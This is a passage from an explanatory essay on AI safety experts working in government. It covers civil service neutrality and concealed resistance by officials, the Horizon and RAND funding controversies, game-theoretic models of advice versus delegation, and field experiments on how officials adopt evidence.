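Whittlestone insists that the second kind of policy must "genuinely" serve the government's other goals, and she rejects pushing safety measures under false pretences. Her condition is partly about honesty and partly about who gets to decide.

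### The duty to serve governments one disagrees with

Voters can remove a minister who regulates AI too much or too little, but they can't remove a tester or a drafter. When a tester makes important choices that nobody senior reviews, the tester's views become policy without anyone agreeing to them. The case for implementing jobs rests partly on this freedom from scrutiny, so the stronger that case is, the more serious this objection becomes.

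Britain addresses this through the Civil Service Code. According to the Institute for Government, the Code is part of every civil servant's contract, has a basis in a 2010 law, and sets out four values: integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Civil servants must serve the government of the day to the best of their ability, whatever their own politics. Under the Welsh Government's *Civil Service code*, they must not "frustrate the implementation of policies once decisions are taken" by declining to act on those decisions.

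The same passage forbids officials to "ignore inconvenient facts or relevant considerations" when they give advice. An official who leaves a serious AI risk out of a briefing because the minister finds the subject tiresome therefore breaks the Code, as does one who deliberately delays carrying out a decision. Neutrality limits how officials may act on their opinions, but it doesn't excuse them from giving unwelcome evidence. The Code also doesn't cover private beliefs, so someone who joined the civil service out of fear of AI can follow it.

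An official who thinks an instruction breaks the Code can complain, if necessary to the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator. If that fails and the official still can't carry out the instruction, they are expected to resign under the Code. Special advisers, the political aides whom ministers choose, have more latitude. The 2010 law exempts them from the requirements to be objective and impartial because their political allegiance is openly known.

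American federal employees have no single equivalent. They swear an oath to the Constitution, not to the president. The Hatch Act of 1939 restricts their party-political activity, ethics rules forbid them to favour any private organisation, and a criminal law generally bars them from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. In January 2025 Trump issued an order that explicitly requires career staff in jobs that influence policy to carry out his administration's policies faithfully, and makes failure to do so grounds for dismissal. The order doesn't require them to support him personally.

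### Discretion, advice and resistance

Some officials resist anyway. In *The Ethics of Dissent* (2006), the public administration scholar Rosemary O'Leary uses the term "guerrilla government" for career officials working against their superiors' wishes, usually from within and usually without telling them. In one of her cases, irrigation was drying up the Stillwater wetlands in Nevada. Wildlife officials there quietly worked with environmental groups and reporters to build support for a law that would let the government buy water for the wetlands. Congress passed it in 1990.

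Many readers will sympathise with the officials in Nevada. In O'Leary's account, some such officials protect the public from a bad decision, while others pursue a private obsession, and it can be hard for the official to tell which. She expected the practice to continue whatever the rules were, and advised managers to listen to dissenters and give them several legitimate ways to object.

Her work helps to distinguish three kinds of behaviour that admirers and critics of AI safety staff tend to lump together. Suppose a minister tells a testing team to stop working on biological weapons and concentrate on hacking. The team uses lawful discretion when it decides how many times to attempt each hacking test, because the minister left that choice to them. A tester who sends the minister evidence that dropping biology is a mistake, and then drops it when the minister insists, is giving open advice.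 A tester who agrees to drop biology but then charges biology tests to the hacking budget is engaging in concealed resistance, even if biology is the greater danger.

The case is harder to judge if the minister never mentioned biology. A team that spends a fifth of its time on biology tests may be using its judgement, as the minister would want. But if it avoids asking the minister because it expects the answer to be no, it is close to resistance, even though it has broken no instruction. A practical check is whether the team would be happy to list the tests in its next report to the minister.

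An official who believes AI could kill everyone may feel that the stakes justify hiding things from ministers. But that official could be wrong about the risk, and discovery would also hurt honest colleagues, because ministers would then have good reason to doubt the next warning from any safety official.

### Horizon, RAND and the donors

The most damaging attacks on the legitimacy of AI safety staff have been about money. In October 2023 Politico reported on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical expertise and helps them find placements in government and think tanks. The placements last one or two years, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* (2023). Fortune (2023) says Politico found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices,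 federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy is a foundation whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics feared that the fellows would shift Washington's attention from more immediate risks to long-term ones.

In December, a second Politico story reported that RAND Corporation staff had given the White House substantial drafts for Executive Order 14110, particularly the section containing the duty to report tests of large models. RAND is a think tank led by Jason Matheny, the former White House official who had founded CSET. According to Liberty Nation, an AI researcher told Politico that RAND had gone from a "technical assistance operation" to an "influence operation" by recommending key provisions first instead of helping the administration with its own priorities.

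RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, answered that the organisation exists to do research and share it with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). RAND has also said that Matheny himself had no role in writing the order. But at an internal meeting shortly before Biden signed it, Matheny claimed that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action".

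Senator Ted Cruz raised the issue in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. The official testified only 41 days before Biden signed the order, when drafting was probably well advanced, so the match could mean that RAND shaped the order or that the official already knew what it would contain. Cruz also cited $16 million that Open Philanthropy had given RAND, and Matheny's seat on a trust that oversees Anthropic.

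By the distinction above, RAND gave advice, because White House staff chose to use its drafts and Biden reviewed the text before he signed it. But only the White House could see RAND's role. The public learned of it from reporters some six weeks after the order came out, and so couldn't weigh the donors' interests while it mattered.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* extended the charge to the Trump years in 2025 and included Horizon's defence. Horizon said "we do not take or advance particular policy positions", that host offices direct the fellows' work, and that it doesn't screen applicants for their views. It had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Some fellows have published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI. This is a decent answer to the suggestion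 that donors give the fellows orders, but a weaker one to the worry that donors choose which subjects get extra staff. A foundation that pays for AI experts will get more attention for AI without telling anyone what to think.

The story contains little evidence of influence. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority for advanced chips. His office didn't reply when asked whether the fellow had helped. Neither this story nor Cruz's letter to RAND identifies a fellow who defied the office they worked for.

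Cruz had a stronger point about disclosure. Many outside experts enter agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which is how Ben Buchanan moved from Georgetown to the White House. Agencies don't have to report these assignments to the government's personnel office, as Cruz complained in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. He suspected that such fellows were working "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people".

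Cui, Ho and colleagues (2024) studied the law in detail in *Governing by Assignment* and found these assignments far more ordinary than the headlines suggested. In 2022, assignees filled nearly one in eight full-time positions at the National Science Foundation. Ethics laws treat them as federal employees for most purposes. The risk depends on the job. An outside expert who hands out grants raises more concern than one doing basic research, and one who runs an agency raises constitutional questions that a temporary statistician doesn't. Cui and colleagues favour closer supervision and more public reporting for senior assignees, and warn that the alternative to such assignments is sometimes "not governing at all".

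Critics have since made the same charge against people who work openly. In late 2024 Cruz asked the Attorney General to investigate whether foreign groups had failed to register as foreign agents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) singles out Britain's Centre for the Governance of AI, which had co-hosted a conference in San Francisco, lobbied officials and submitted comments on policy. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner linked Buchanan's work on chip controls to Moskovitz, who had funded CSET and invested in Anthropic, which supported those controls. The article also noted that donors often back people who already agree with them. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

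## When leaders delegate to experts and when they only consult them

Senator Cruz complained that outside fellows might want something different from the officials they worked for. Economists and political scientists have studied a general version of this problem since the early 1980s, using mathematical models of a leader who has the power to decide and an expert who knows more. These researchers disagree about how far the expert's influence depends on sharing the leader's aims. The answer depends largely on whether the leader can check the expert's reports and how much time the leader has.

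### The standard model

Suppose a minister has to decide how strict a testing rule for AI models should be, on a scale from 0 (no tests) to 1 (the strictest tests anyone has proposed). The right level depends on how dangerous the models are. An expert knows how dangerous they are, but the minister doesn't, and thinks every level from 0 to 1 is equally likely to be right. The expert also wants a stricter rule than the minister would want if the minister knew the facts.

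Let θ be the policy the minister would choose with full information, *y* the policy that results, and *b* the extra strictness the expert wants. Then

*minister's loss = (y − θ)²* and *expert's loss = (y − θ − b)²*.

Because the error is squared, missing by 0.2 is four times as bad as missing by 0.1. A minister who ignores the expert does best by choosing 0.5, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

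*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) asks how much an expert can convey when nobody can check the advice. Suppose the expert's bias *b* is 0.1 and the minister believes any number the expert reports. An expert who sees that θ is 0.4 wants a policy of 0.5 and reports 0.5. A minister who knows about the bias subtracts 0.1, so the expert reports 0.6, and this continues until the reports are uninformative. Crawford and Sobel showed that the expert can still credibly reveal which of several ranges θ lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected mistakes in the proof, but the theorem was right.

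With *b* at 0.1, the expert can send only two meaningful messages, "θ is below 0.3" and "θ is above 0.3". The minister then sets policy at the middle of the reported range, either 0.15 or 0.65. The split falls at 0.3 because an expert who sees exactly 0.3 wants a policy of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. An expert who sees a higher number prefers the second message, and one who sees a lower number prefers the first, so neither has a reason to lie. In general, the split between two messages falls at ½ − 2*b*, and a third message becomes possible only if *b* is below 1/12. The minister's average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. The expert's average loss is *b*² higher, or about 0.041.

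The minister could instead let the expert decide. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares this option with taking advice. The expert then always chooses θ + 0.1, so the minister's loss is only 0.01, about a third of the loss from taking advice, and the expert's loss is zero.

A minister can do better by delegating a decision to an expert than by asking for advice, because the minister can't credibly promise to follow the expert's recommendation. Once the expert has revealed the truth, the minister will want to correct for the expert's bias, and an expert who expects this gives vaguer advice. Lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) make the same point in general terms, explaining that delegation allows more outcomes than advice because each decision no longer has to be the one the leader would choose at the time.

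If *b* is 0.3, the formula puts the split at −0.1, which is off the scale, so advice conveys nothing.

| Arrangement | Minister's loss, *b* = 0.1 | Expert's loss, *b* = 0.1 | Minister's loss, *b* = 0.3 | Expert's loss, *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister ignores the expert | 0.083 | 0.093 | 0.083 | 0.173 |
| Expert advises | 0.031 | 0.041 | 0.083 | 0.173 |
| Expert decides | 0.010 | 0 | 0.090 | 0 |

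Both sides prefer delegation when their aims are close, though advising alone gives the expert more than half the benefit of deciding. When their aims are far apart, the expert still prefers to decide, but the minister does slightly better by ignoring the expert. When *b* is between 0.25 and about 0.29, advice is worthless, but delegating is still better for the minister than guessing.

In this model, an official whose aims are too far from the minister's can't influence policy from either an advisory or an implementing job. The minister also acts on a belief about *b* that may be wrong. Perceived distance seems to have mattered in the removal of the AI researcher Collin Burns from a government post. The model also fits Huber and Shipan's finding that state legislatures wrote longer laws when they were at odds with the executive, since a longer law leaves officials less to decide.

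### Limits, vetoes and yes-or-no questions

Ministers rarely hand over a decision completely. More often they let officials decide within limits, which makes delegation worthwhile in the harder case. Suppose *b* is 0.3 and the minister lets the expert choose any policy up to 0.7. The expert picks θ + 0.3 when θ is below 0.4, and otherwise picks 0.7. The minister's average loss is about 0.054, well below the 0.083 from ignoring the expert. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, call this threshold delegation and find it generally best when the bias is small. A law that requires a regulator to set a compute threshold no lower than some figure works similarly.

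The minister can also keep the decision but restrict the options. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013) studied a leader who can rule out some decisions in advance but can't promise how to choose among the rest. In the example with *b* at 0.3, suppose the minister announces that the rule will be either 0.34 or 0.66. The expert recommends 0.34 when θ is below 0.2 and 0.66 when it is above. A minister who hears the first recommendation would prefer a policy of about 0.1 but has ruled it out, and 0.34 is the better remaining option. The average loss falls to about 0.058, although free discussion between the same two people would convey nothing. A short list of options can therefore improve advice if the leader can't add to the list after hearing it, though in real ministries the officials often write the list.

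Dessein found that a leader who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates outright, unless the conflict between the leader's and the expert's interests is extreme. An expert who fears rejection proposes what the leader will accept, and such proposals reveal less about the facts. Superiors keep a veto in nearly all implementing jobs, so the 0.01 in the table is an optimistic estimate of what they can expect from giving officials discretion.

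The advantage of delegation also depends on the policy being a question of degree. *Accept or Reject*, a paper on decisions with only two outcomes, finds that informative advice then leads to the same result as delegation if the leader has no information of their own. Suppose a minister must decide whether to create a testing institute, and would want one if θ is above 0.5. An expert with *b* at 0.3 recommends one if θ is above 0.2. If the expert says yes, the minister learns only that θ is between 0.2 and 1, but the average of that range is 0.6, so creating the institute is still the better choice. If the expert says no, the average is 0.1, so the minister does not create it. The minister follows the advice in both cases, so the result is the same as if the expert had decided.

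Advisers tend to work on yes-or-no questions, such as whether to hold a summit, create an institute or sign an order. On these questions, an adviser can have as much influence as someone with the power to decide, even when the adviser's aims differ a lot from the leader's, which is a point in favour of advisory jobs. Implementers tend to work on questions of degree, such as where to put a threshold or how many times to run a test, where it matters much more who makes the choice.

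### Superiors who approve what they are given

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) drops the standard model's assumption that a minister has unlimited time to think. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior can always overrule a subordinate but needs to know enough to choose something better. A superior who hasn't studied the question approves the proposal, because picking an alternative blindly would probably be worse. For example, a minister who signs forty papers a week and reads six has formal authority over all forty and real authority over six at most.

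In their model both people choose how hard to work at understanding the question. Let *E* be the chance that the superior learns enough to choose alone, *e* the chance that the subordinate finds a workable plan, and *α* the share of the best plan's value that the superior gets from the subordinate's favourite. Before subtracting the cost of the superior's own time, the superior gets

*E + (1 − E) × e × α*

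of the value of the best plan. Subordinates put in less effort when they expect someone to overrule them, so suppose for simplicity that *e* = 1 − *E*. If *α* is 0.9, a superior who never looks gets 0.9, while one who works out the answer half the time gets only 0.725. If *α* is 0.6, never looking gives 0.6 and looking half the time gives 0.65. Supervision can thus leave a superior worse off when aims are close, because it discourages the subordinate from finding good plans.

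Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run organisations keep superiors somewhat overloaded, because a superior with spare time can't credibly promise not to interfere. Urgency has a similar effect, because it leaves the superior time for only a quick check. This supports the earlier argument that officials have a lot of influence under a short deadline. But Aghion and Tirole also suggest that a late proposal could make the superior suspect that the subordinate has something to hide, and examine it more closely. An official who delays a submission to rush the minister takes that risk.

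They also find that an official who expects to be overruled may withhold information that would help the superior investigate, and is more likely to do so when the two have different aims. In the basic model, however, an official with the right to decide always gains from a better-informed superior, because the superior can suggest a plan when the official has none but can't impose it.

The theory has two weaknesses when applied to AI policy. First, it assumes that the subordinate's favourite plan gives the superior at least some benefit, but a minister who thinks officials might propose something disastrous has no reason to sign what they send. Second, it leaves out interested outsiders, such as the AI companies that complain to ministers about decisions they dislike.

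### Experts who first have to become experts

So far, the expert has either known the answer from the start or learned it for a particular decision. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, asked why an official would spend years acquiring expertise. In their model, officials are either "zealots", who care about policy, or "slackers", who care only about their pay, which is higher in the private sector. A legislature can't tell the two apart. It decides how much discretion to give officials, and can give more to those who have become experts.

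Slackers never learn anything that is useful only in government, and they leave for better pay. For a zealot, the decision comes down to simple arithmetic. Let *c* be the cost of learning, *v₁* the value of using the knowledge now, *v₂* the value of staying on as a trusted expert rather than leaving the work to a replacement, *d* the pay given up by staying, and *p* the chance of keeping the job. A zealot learns if

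*v₁ + p(v₂ − d) > c*.

With invented values of *c* = 5, *v₁* = 3, *v₂* = 6 and *d* = 2, learning is worthwhile only if *p* is above one half. If the legislature offers experienced experts no extra discretion, *v₂* might fall to 3, and learning is then never worthwhile, even in a completely secure job. So discretion and job security encourage learning only in combination. Irving describes the same kind of incentive when saying that staff at the UK institute earn more freedom by getting results.

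Gailmard and Patty conclude that a legislature can have "politicized competence" or no competence at all. Their model produces neutral experts, who would carry out anybody's policy equally well, only when officials and legislators want exactly the same thing. This is a problem for critics who want governments to hire AI experts without strong views about AI. In the model, people become experts and stay only because they have strong views, and the legislature gets their expertise by letting policy move towards what they want. When officials' aims are too far from its own, the legislature would have to concede too much, so it gives them no discretion even though it then gets no expertise.

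In the model, a zealot who expects an equally committed replacement has less reason to stay or to learn, because the replacement will do the work. If most candidates for AI safety jobs are equally keen, each of them makes less difference by taking one.

Gailmard and Patty say their argument applies to skills that are worth more inside government than outside, and that the ordinary job market rewards other skills. It therefore fits AI safety staff less well for skills such as breaking a model's safeguards. AI companies will pay well for those, so a person with no interest in policy might learn them at a government institute and then leave. The argument fits better for knowledge such as how to get an export rule through five departments. But when the gap between government and private salaries is large enough, even zealots stop investing in expertise.

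A leader may even prefer an expert who disagrees a little. In *Benefiting from bias*, Ian Ball and Xin Gao show that under certain conditions a slightly biased agent gathers enough extra information to make up for the bias. In their model, the leader's best rules cap high decisions and forbid a range of choices around the agent's initial favourite. An agent who can't simply pick that favourite has more reason to investigate. For a testing team, the equivalent would be a rule against reporting "moderate risk", if that is what the team reports when it hasn't investigated thoroughly.

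### Evidence that the leader can check

The standard model's conclusions about advice all depend on the minister being unable to check it. In 1981, a year before Crawford and Sobel's paper, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied experts who can prove what they know. Kartik summarises this approach in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* as one where the expert may withhold information but can't lie.

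Suppose the expert can either show the minister a test result that proves θ or keep quiet. The minister knows that the expert wants strict rules, so takes silence as a sign that the result was reassuring. An expert who has found θ = 0.9 therefore shows it. Once all experts with results near 0.9 do so, the minister infers a lower θ from silence, so an expert with 0.8 wants to show that result too. The same reasoning applies to each lower result, until the minister takes silence to mean θ = 0 and every expert with a result above zero does better by showing it. The minister then learns θ exactly and sets the policy equal to it.

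When the expert brings proof, the minister's loss is zero whether *b* is 0.1 or 0.3, and the expert's loss is *b*², which is 0.01 or 0.09. The minister therefore does better with this kind of advice than with delegation, however far apart their preferences are. The expert would still rather decide, but an expert with *b* at 0.3 cuts their loss from 0.173 to 0.09 by bringing proof instead of an opinion. This is the best theoretical argument for using model evaluations as advice, because they let someone whom the minister doesn't fully trust still be useful.

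This conclusion holds only under demanding conditions. The minister must know that the expert has a test result, because otherwise silence might only mean that nobody ran the test. Somebody must also be able to check the result. The UK institute's published results on Mythos mostly meet these conditions. Its later warning to Burnham doesn't, so it is closer to the kind of advice Crawford and Sobel describe.

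An expert can also mislead with true results by choosing which ones to show. If a harmless model has a 10% chance of producing an alarming result on any one test, a team that runs twenty tests will probably get at least one. A minister who sees only that result will overestimate the danger. Publishing the list of tests before running them would mostly prevent this.

Kartik's own model covers cases between those where experts can prove their claims and those where they can say anything without consequences. Experts can exaggerate, but doing so harms them, which in government might mean a damaged career. They tend to inflate their reports, which the leader learns to discount. How easily people can manipulate information also affects whether a leader should delegate or ask for advice. A government that makes test results harder to distort has less reason to hand over the decision.

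### More than one adviser, and more than one decision

Ministers have several advisers, and having more is not always better. Park and Squintani (2024), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, compare an adviser who shares the leader's views but is poorly informed, or has the same information as the leader, with one who is more biased but knows something new. A minister faces roughly this trade-off when choosing between a researcher from the testing institute and a political aide, whose advice is easy to trust but may tell the minister little.

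Liang's *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* models advice that passes through a senior official between the minister and the junior expert. If the senior official is biased in the opposite direction from the junior, filtering what the junior says can make the junior more willing to reveal the truth. Advice can then work better than delegation, reversing Dessein's result. A safety researcher who reports through a manager worried about growth might therefore be more useful to the minister than one who reports directly.

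The standard model also treats the decision as final. Aghion and Tirole consider officials who can act without prior approval, but whose superiors can overrule them afterwards at a loss. In the example, suppose the minister loses 0.02 by overruling the expert. If *b* is 0.1, the minister loses only 0.01 by accepting the expert's decision, so it stands. If *b* is 0.3, the minister would lose 0.09 by accepting the expert's preferred policy, and so would overrule it. But the minister would accept a policy about 0.14 beyond what they want, since 0.14² is just under 0.02. Implementers thus have more room when their choices are harder to undo.

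Reputation can take the place of formal delegation if the same people deal with each other often enough. In Alonso and Matouschek's model, a long-serving leader faces a series of short-lived experts, and may keep a promise to follow their advice so that later experts will be honest. In government, the minister usually leaves before the civil servant, so the official has more reason to protect a reputation. An AI adviser who exaggerates one danger may find it hard to get ministers to listen to a warning about the next.

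Finally, the expert and the minister may want the same thing but disagree about the facts. Suppose the minister thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, while the expert puts the chance at 60%. A test gives an alarming result 80% of the time if the model is dangerous and 20% of the time if it isn't. After an alarming result, the minister's estimate rises to about 17% and the expert's to about 86%. The minister could easily mistake the remaining disagreement for a difference in aims.

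But the expert has a good reason to run the test. The expert expects it to raise the minister's estimate from 5% to about 10% on average, while the minister expects no change on average. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) study how people who disagree like this expect one another to respond to new information. They find that these expectations lead advisers to reveal more in some settings and less in others, so a leader with an extra adviser can end up worse informed. For example, an adviser who expects a colleague's test to convince the minister anyway may stay silent.

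## What experiments and administrative data show about advice and discretion

Researchers have run experiments on mayors and purchasing officers, and analysed millions of government records, to learn how often leaders listen to experts and how much it matters who carries out their decisions. The decisions they studied concerned tax letters, office supplies and benefit claims, not AI. But the studies have comparison groups, which accounts by insiders such as Irving and Ball lack.

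### Forty-five minutes with a mayor

In late 2016, newly elected and re-elected Brazilian mayors went to a training convention in Brasília. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors in their sample to a 45-minute session on sending reminder letters to taxpayers. A local instructor explained how much such letters had raised tax payments in earlier experiments and handed out a short written summary. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

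Interviewers who didn't know whom the researchers had invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. In the group without invitations, 31.7% of the officials they reached said their municipality sent reminders. Attending the session raised that figure by 10.3 percentage points. Because mayors who choose to attend may be keener than the rest, the researchers estimated this effect by comparing everyone they had invited with everyone they hadn't, then scaling up the difference to account for invitees who didn't attend.

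So about one in ten of the mayors who heard the evidence adopted a policy that they would not otherwise have adopted. Counting the invited mayors who didn't attend, it took about 26 invitations to change one municipality's policy. The estimated effect of hearing the evidence has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points.

Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, easy to send and uncontroversial. Brazilian mayors also have a lot of power over local policy. An adviser who wants a president to regulate a powerful industry has a much harder job. The researchers couldn't rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked just as well. They could see whether municipalities sent letters, but not whether the letters brought in more tax.

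After the session, the municipalities' tax officials also had more accurate beliefs about what the letters achieve, although only the mayors had received invitations. Some of the information apparently reached the people who would have to act on it, which is encouraging for advisers.

### How officials weigh a result

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, to estimate the effect of a programme for young children. The officials could then give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States in exchange for the result of a real study. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Most moved their estimates towards the result, though about a quarter didn't change theirs. Officials gave a study with about 11 times as many participants as another only 1.8 times the weight, when under simple assumptions they should have given it 11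 times.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, looked more closely at the mistakes people make. They recruited 400 people through workshops and at the headquarters of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only about a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The others were researchers and aid agency staff. Participants first spread probabilities over the possible effects of a school programme, then saw invented study results, and then spread the probabilities again. This let the researchers calculate how much weight, *k*, each person put on the new result:

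*new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate)*.

Someone with a *k* of 0 ignores the study, and someone with a *k* of 1 adopts its result. The researchers randomly gave some people good news, a result above their earlier estimate, and others bad news, a result below it. In one of the main comparisons, *k* was about 0.17 higher for good news. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 3 percentage points. With a *k* of 0.5 for good news, a result of 5 points raises the estimate to 4. With a *k* of 0.33 for bad news, a result of 1 point lowers it only to about 2.3. An official who keeps responding to mixed results like this will become too optimistic over time.

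Participants also paid too little attention to how precise a result was. Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical participant's beliefs after reading six studies. The participant would expect an effect of 4.5 points, compared with 4.1 for someone who weighed the evidence correctly. They would also be 95% sure that the true effect lay within a range 2.2 points wide, when the evidence justified a range of 3.2.

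These biases are less certain than the simulation suggests. Only 55% of the answers implied a *k* between 0 and 1, and among those answers the preference for good news was too small to distinguish from chance. Hjort and colleagues looked for the same preference among their Brazilian officials and didn't find it. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 people to divide real money between two programmes and further research. The participants, who knew that one person's choice would take effect, did respond to uncertainty. They gave a programme 7.1 percentage points more of the money when its estimated effects were a point higher, and 8.4 points less when the estimates were less precise.

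Policymakers began with higher and more confident estimates than researchers did, even though they knew less about the programmes. An adviser who brings a minister disappointing results should probably expect resistance. Vivalt and Coville also found that one easy change helps, which is to report how many observations a result is based on instead of a statistical range. The UK institute did this when it stated that Mythos completed an attack in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%, and a minister is more likely to sense this uncertainty from "three of ten" than from a pair of percentages.

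### When the expert outweighs the study

Advisers bring their own judgement as well as evidence. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) had policymakers choose between programmes that differed in their estimated effect on school enrolment and in whether a local expert recommended them. On average, policymakers accepted an estimated effect 5.4 percentage points smaller if the expert backed the programme, a difference larger than the full effect of most real programmes of this kind. They would have chosen a programme estimated to raise enrolment by 1 point over one estimated to raise it by 6 if the expert recommended only the first.

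The choices were hypothetical, and the expert may have known things that the studies missed. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that trusted advisers can have a large effect, for better or worse, because the expert's advice could sway the policymakers even when it contradicted the figures. If ministers treat advice on AI similarly, the choice of adviser could matter more than the quality of the test results.

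Officials may also undervalue strong evidence. Nakajima (2021) found that education officials in American states and school districts preferred large studies from places like their own, but didn't prefer experiments to observational studies, which are usually weaker evidence of cause and effect. Training may help. According to VoxDev's *Training policymakers in econometrics*, Pakistani deputy ministers who were taught about causal evidence asked for more of it afterwards and responded to it more.

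### What American cities kept

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) studies a setting where adopting good ideas should have been easy. The Behavioural Insights Team, a company that grew out of a British government unit, tests small changes to official letters and emails. Between 2015 and 2019 its North American office ran 73 randomised trials with 30 American cities. In one, half the people with unpaid traffic fines got the usual letter and the other half got a simpler one. The changes cost very little, city staff helped design them, and the trials took place in the cities themselves.

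Two to six years after the trials, the cities were using the tested change in 20 cases (27%). The quality of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the changes that had clearly worked and 25% of those that had seemed to backfire. Adoption rose from 17% for changes with effects in the bottom third to 38% for those in the top third, but chance could explain that gap.

Whether the city kept the change depended most on whether it had already been sending the letter before the trial. Cities kept the change in 14 of the 21 cases (67%) where they had, and kept the new letter in 6 of the 52 cases (12%) where the city and the company had created one for the trial. The gap was 55 percentage points, while academics and staff of similar units had predicted 11.

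DellaVigna and colleagues concluded that the gap was mainly due to inertia. A city that already sends a letter has someone whose job is to send it, and that person can easily change the wording, but a new letter stops going out unless somebody makes it part of their job. Almost every city that dropped a new letter sent nothing in its place. Postage didn't explain the gap, which was similar for emails and other online messages. Better-run cities already having more letters didn't fully explain it either, since the gap also appeared within individual cities.

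The researchers didn't assign old and new letters at random, so an unmeasured difference between the trials might explain part of the gap. But the gap is too large to dismiss easily, and it may help explain the Brazilian result. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session persuaded more mayors in municipalities that were already sending something to taxpayers.

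Adoption is also low for interventions other than letters. DellaVigna and colleagues cite one study in which 24% of 41 American-funded development projects grew to reach more than a million people, and another in which China's government extended 54% of 633 regional policy experiments nationwide.

An AI safety official could take the American cities' experience as a reason to choose an implementing job, because a test result is much more likely to have a lasting effect if a routine for using it already exists. Kendall and Jarvis's letter after the Mythos tests likewise relied on existing schemes. The cities also offer a reason to advise. When the researchers asked city staff what would most help them adopt successful changes, the staff rated priority from decision-makers above money, training and logistical support, and put stronger evidence near the bottom.

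### Purchasing officers in Punjab

Studies of implementers often look at government purchasing because researchers can compare the prices different officials pay for the same thing. For *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Bandiera, Best and colleagues worked with the government of Punjab, a Pakistani province of 110 million people. When a teacher asks for pens, the school's purchasing officer collects quotes, picks a seller and takes delivery. The officer then sends the paperwork to a separate auditing office, which must approve the payment and can delay it by demanding more documents. Officers said incomplete paperwork was more likely to hurt their careers than overpaying.

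The researchers randomly divided about 600 officers into four groups. One group got more autonomy: its members could spend about $1,000 in cash without prior approval, and a checklist limited the documents that auditors could demand for other purchases. Another group could earn bonuses of up to two months' salary for getting good value. A third got both the autonomy and the bonuses, and the fourth carried on as before. To compare prices fairly, the researchers collected detailed descriptions of about 21,000 purchases of 25 kinds of ordinary goods, such as printing paper and cleaning products.

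Autonomy cut prices by 8% to 9% without changing what the officers bought. Bonuses alone cut them by about 3%, which could easily have been chance. Both effects depended on the auditors. Autonomy made no difference to prices where auditors approved purchases promptly, but cut them by up to 20% where auditors left many approvals until the last month of the financial year. Bonuses had the opposite pattern, cutting prices by 6% under prompt auditors and not at all under the slowest ones. An officer has little reason to bargain hard if a slow auditor will drive up the price anyway.

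The comparison between auditors deserves some caution, because the researchers decided to make it only after the experiment had started. Still, it fits the simple model they use to explain their results. In the model, officers and auditors are each either good or bad, where a bad one is corrupt or lazy. To draw one of their charts, the researchers assumed these prices for an item that should cost 100:

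| | Good auditor | Bad auditor | No auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good officer | 100 | 135 | 100 |
| Bad officer | 113 | 138 | 123 |

If half the officers and half the auditors are bad and they meet at random, the average price is 121.5 with auditors and 111.5 without them, so autonomy saves money. If only one auditor in ten is bad, the average is 109.5 with auditors and still 111.5 without, so autonomy costs money. Autonomy helps when supervisors are no better than the people they supervise, and does harm when they are much better. Theorists of delegation reach a similar conclusion about experts whose aims differ from the leader's.

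The experiment therefore gives AI testers a reason to want fewer slow approvals, but it doesn't imply that they should work without supervision, since the officers in Punjab still faced audits after the end of the year. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article about the experiment, adds that jobs with more freedom might eventually attract more dishonest applicants. The experiment couldn't detect this because it studied officers already in post.

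### How much the individual matters

The Punjab experiment changed the rules for a group of officials, but somebody deciding whether to take a government job needs to know how much difference it makes who holds it.

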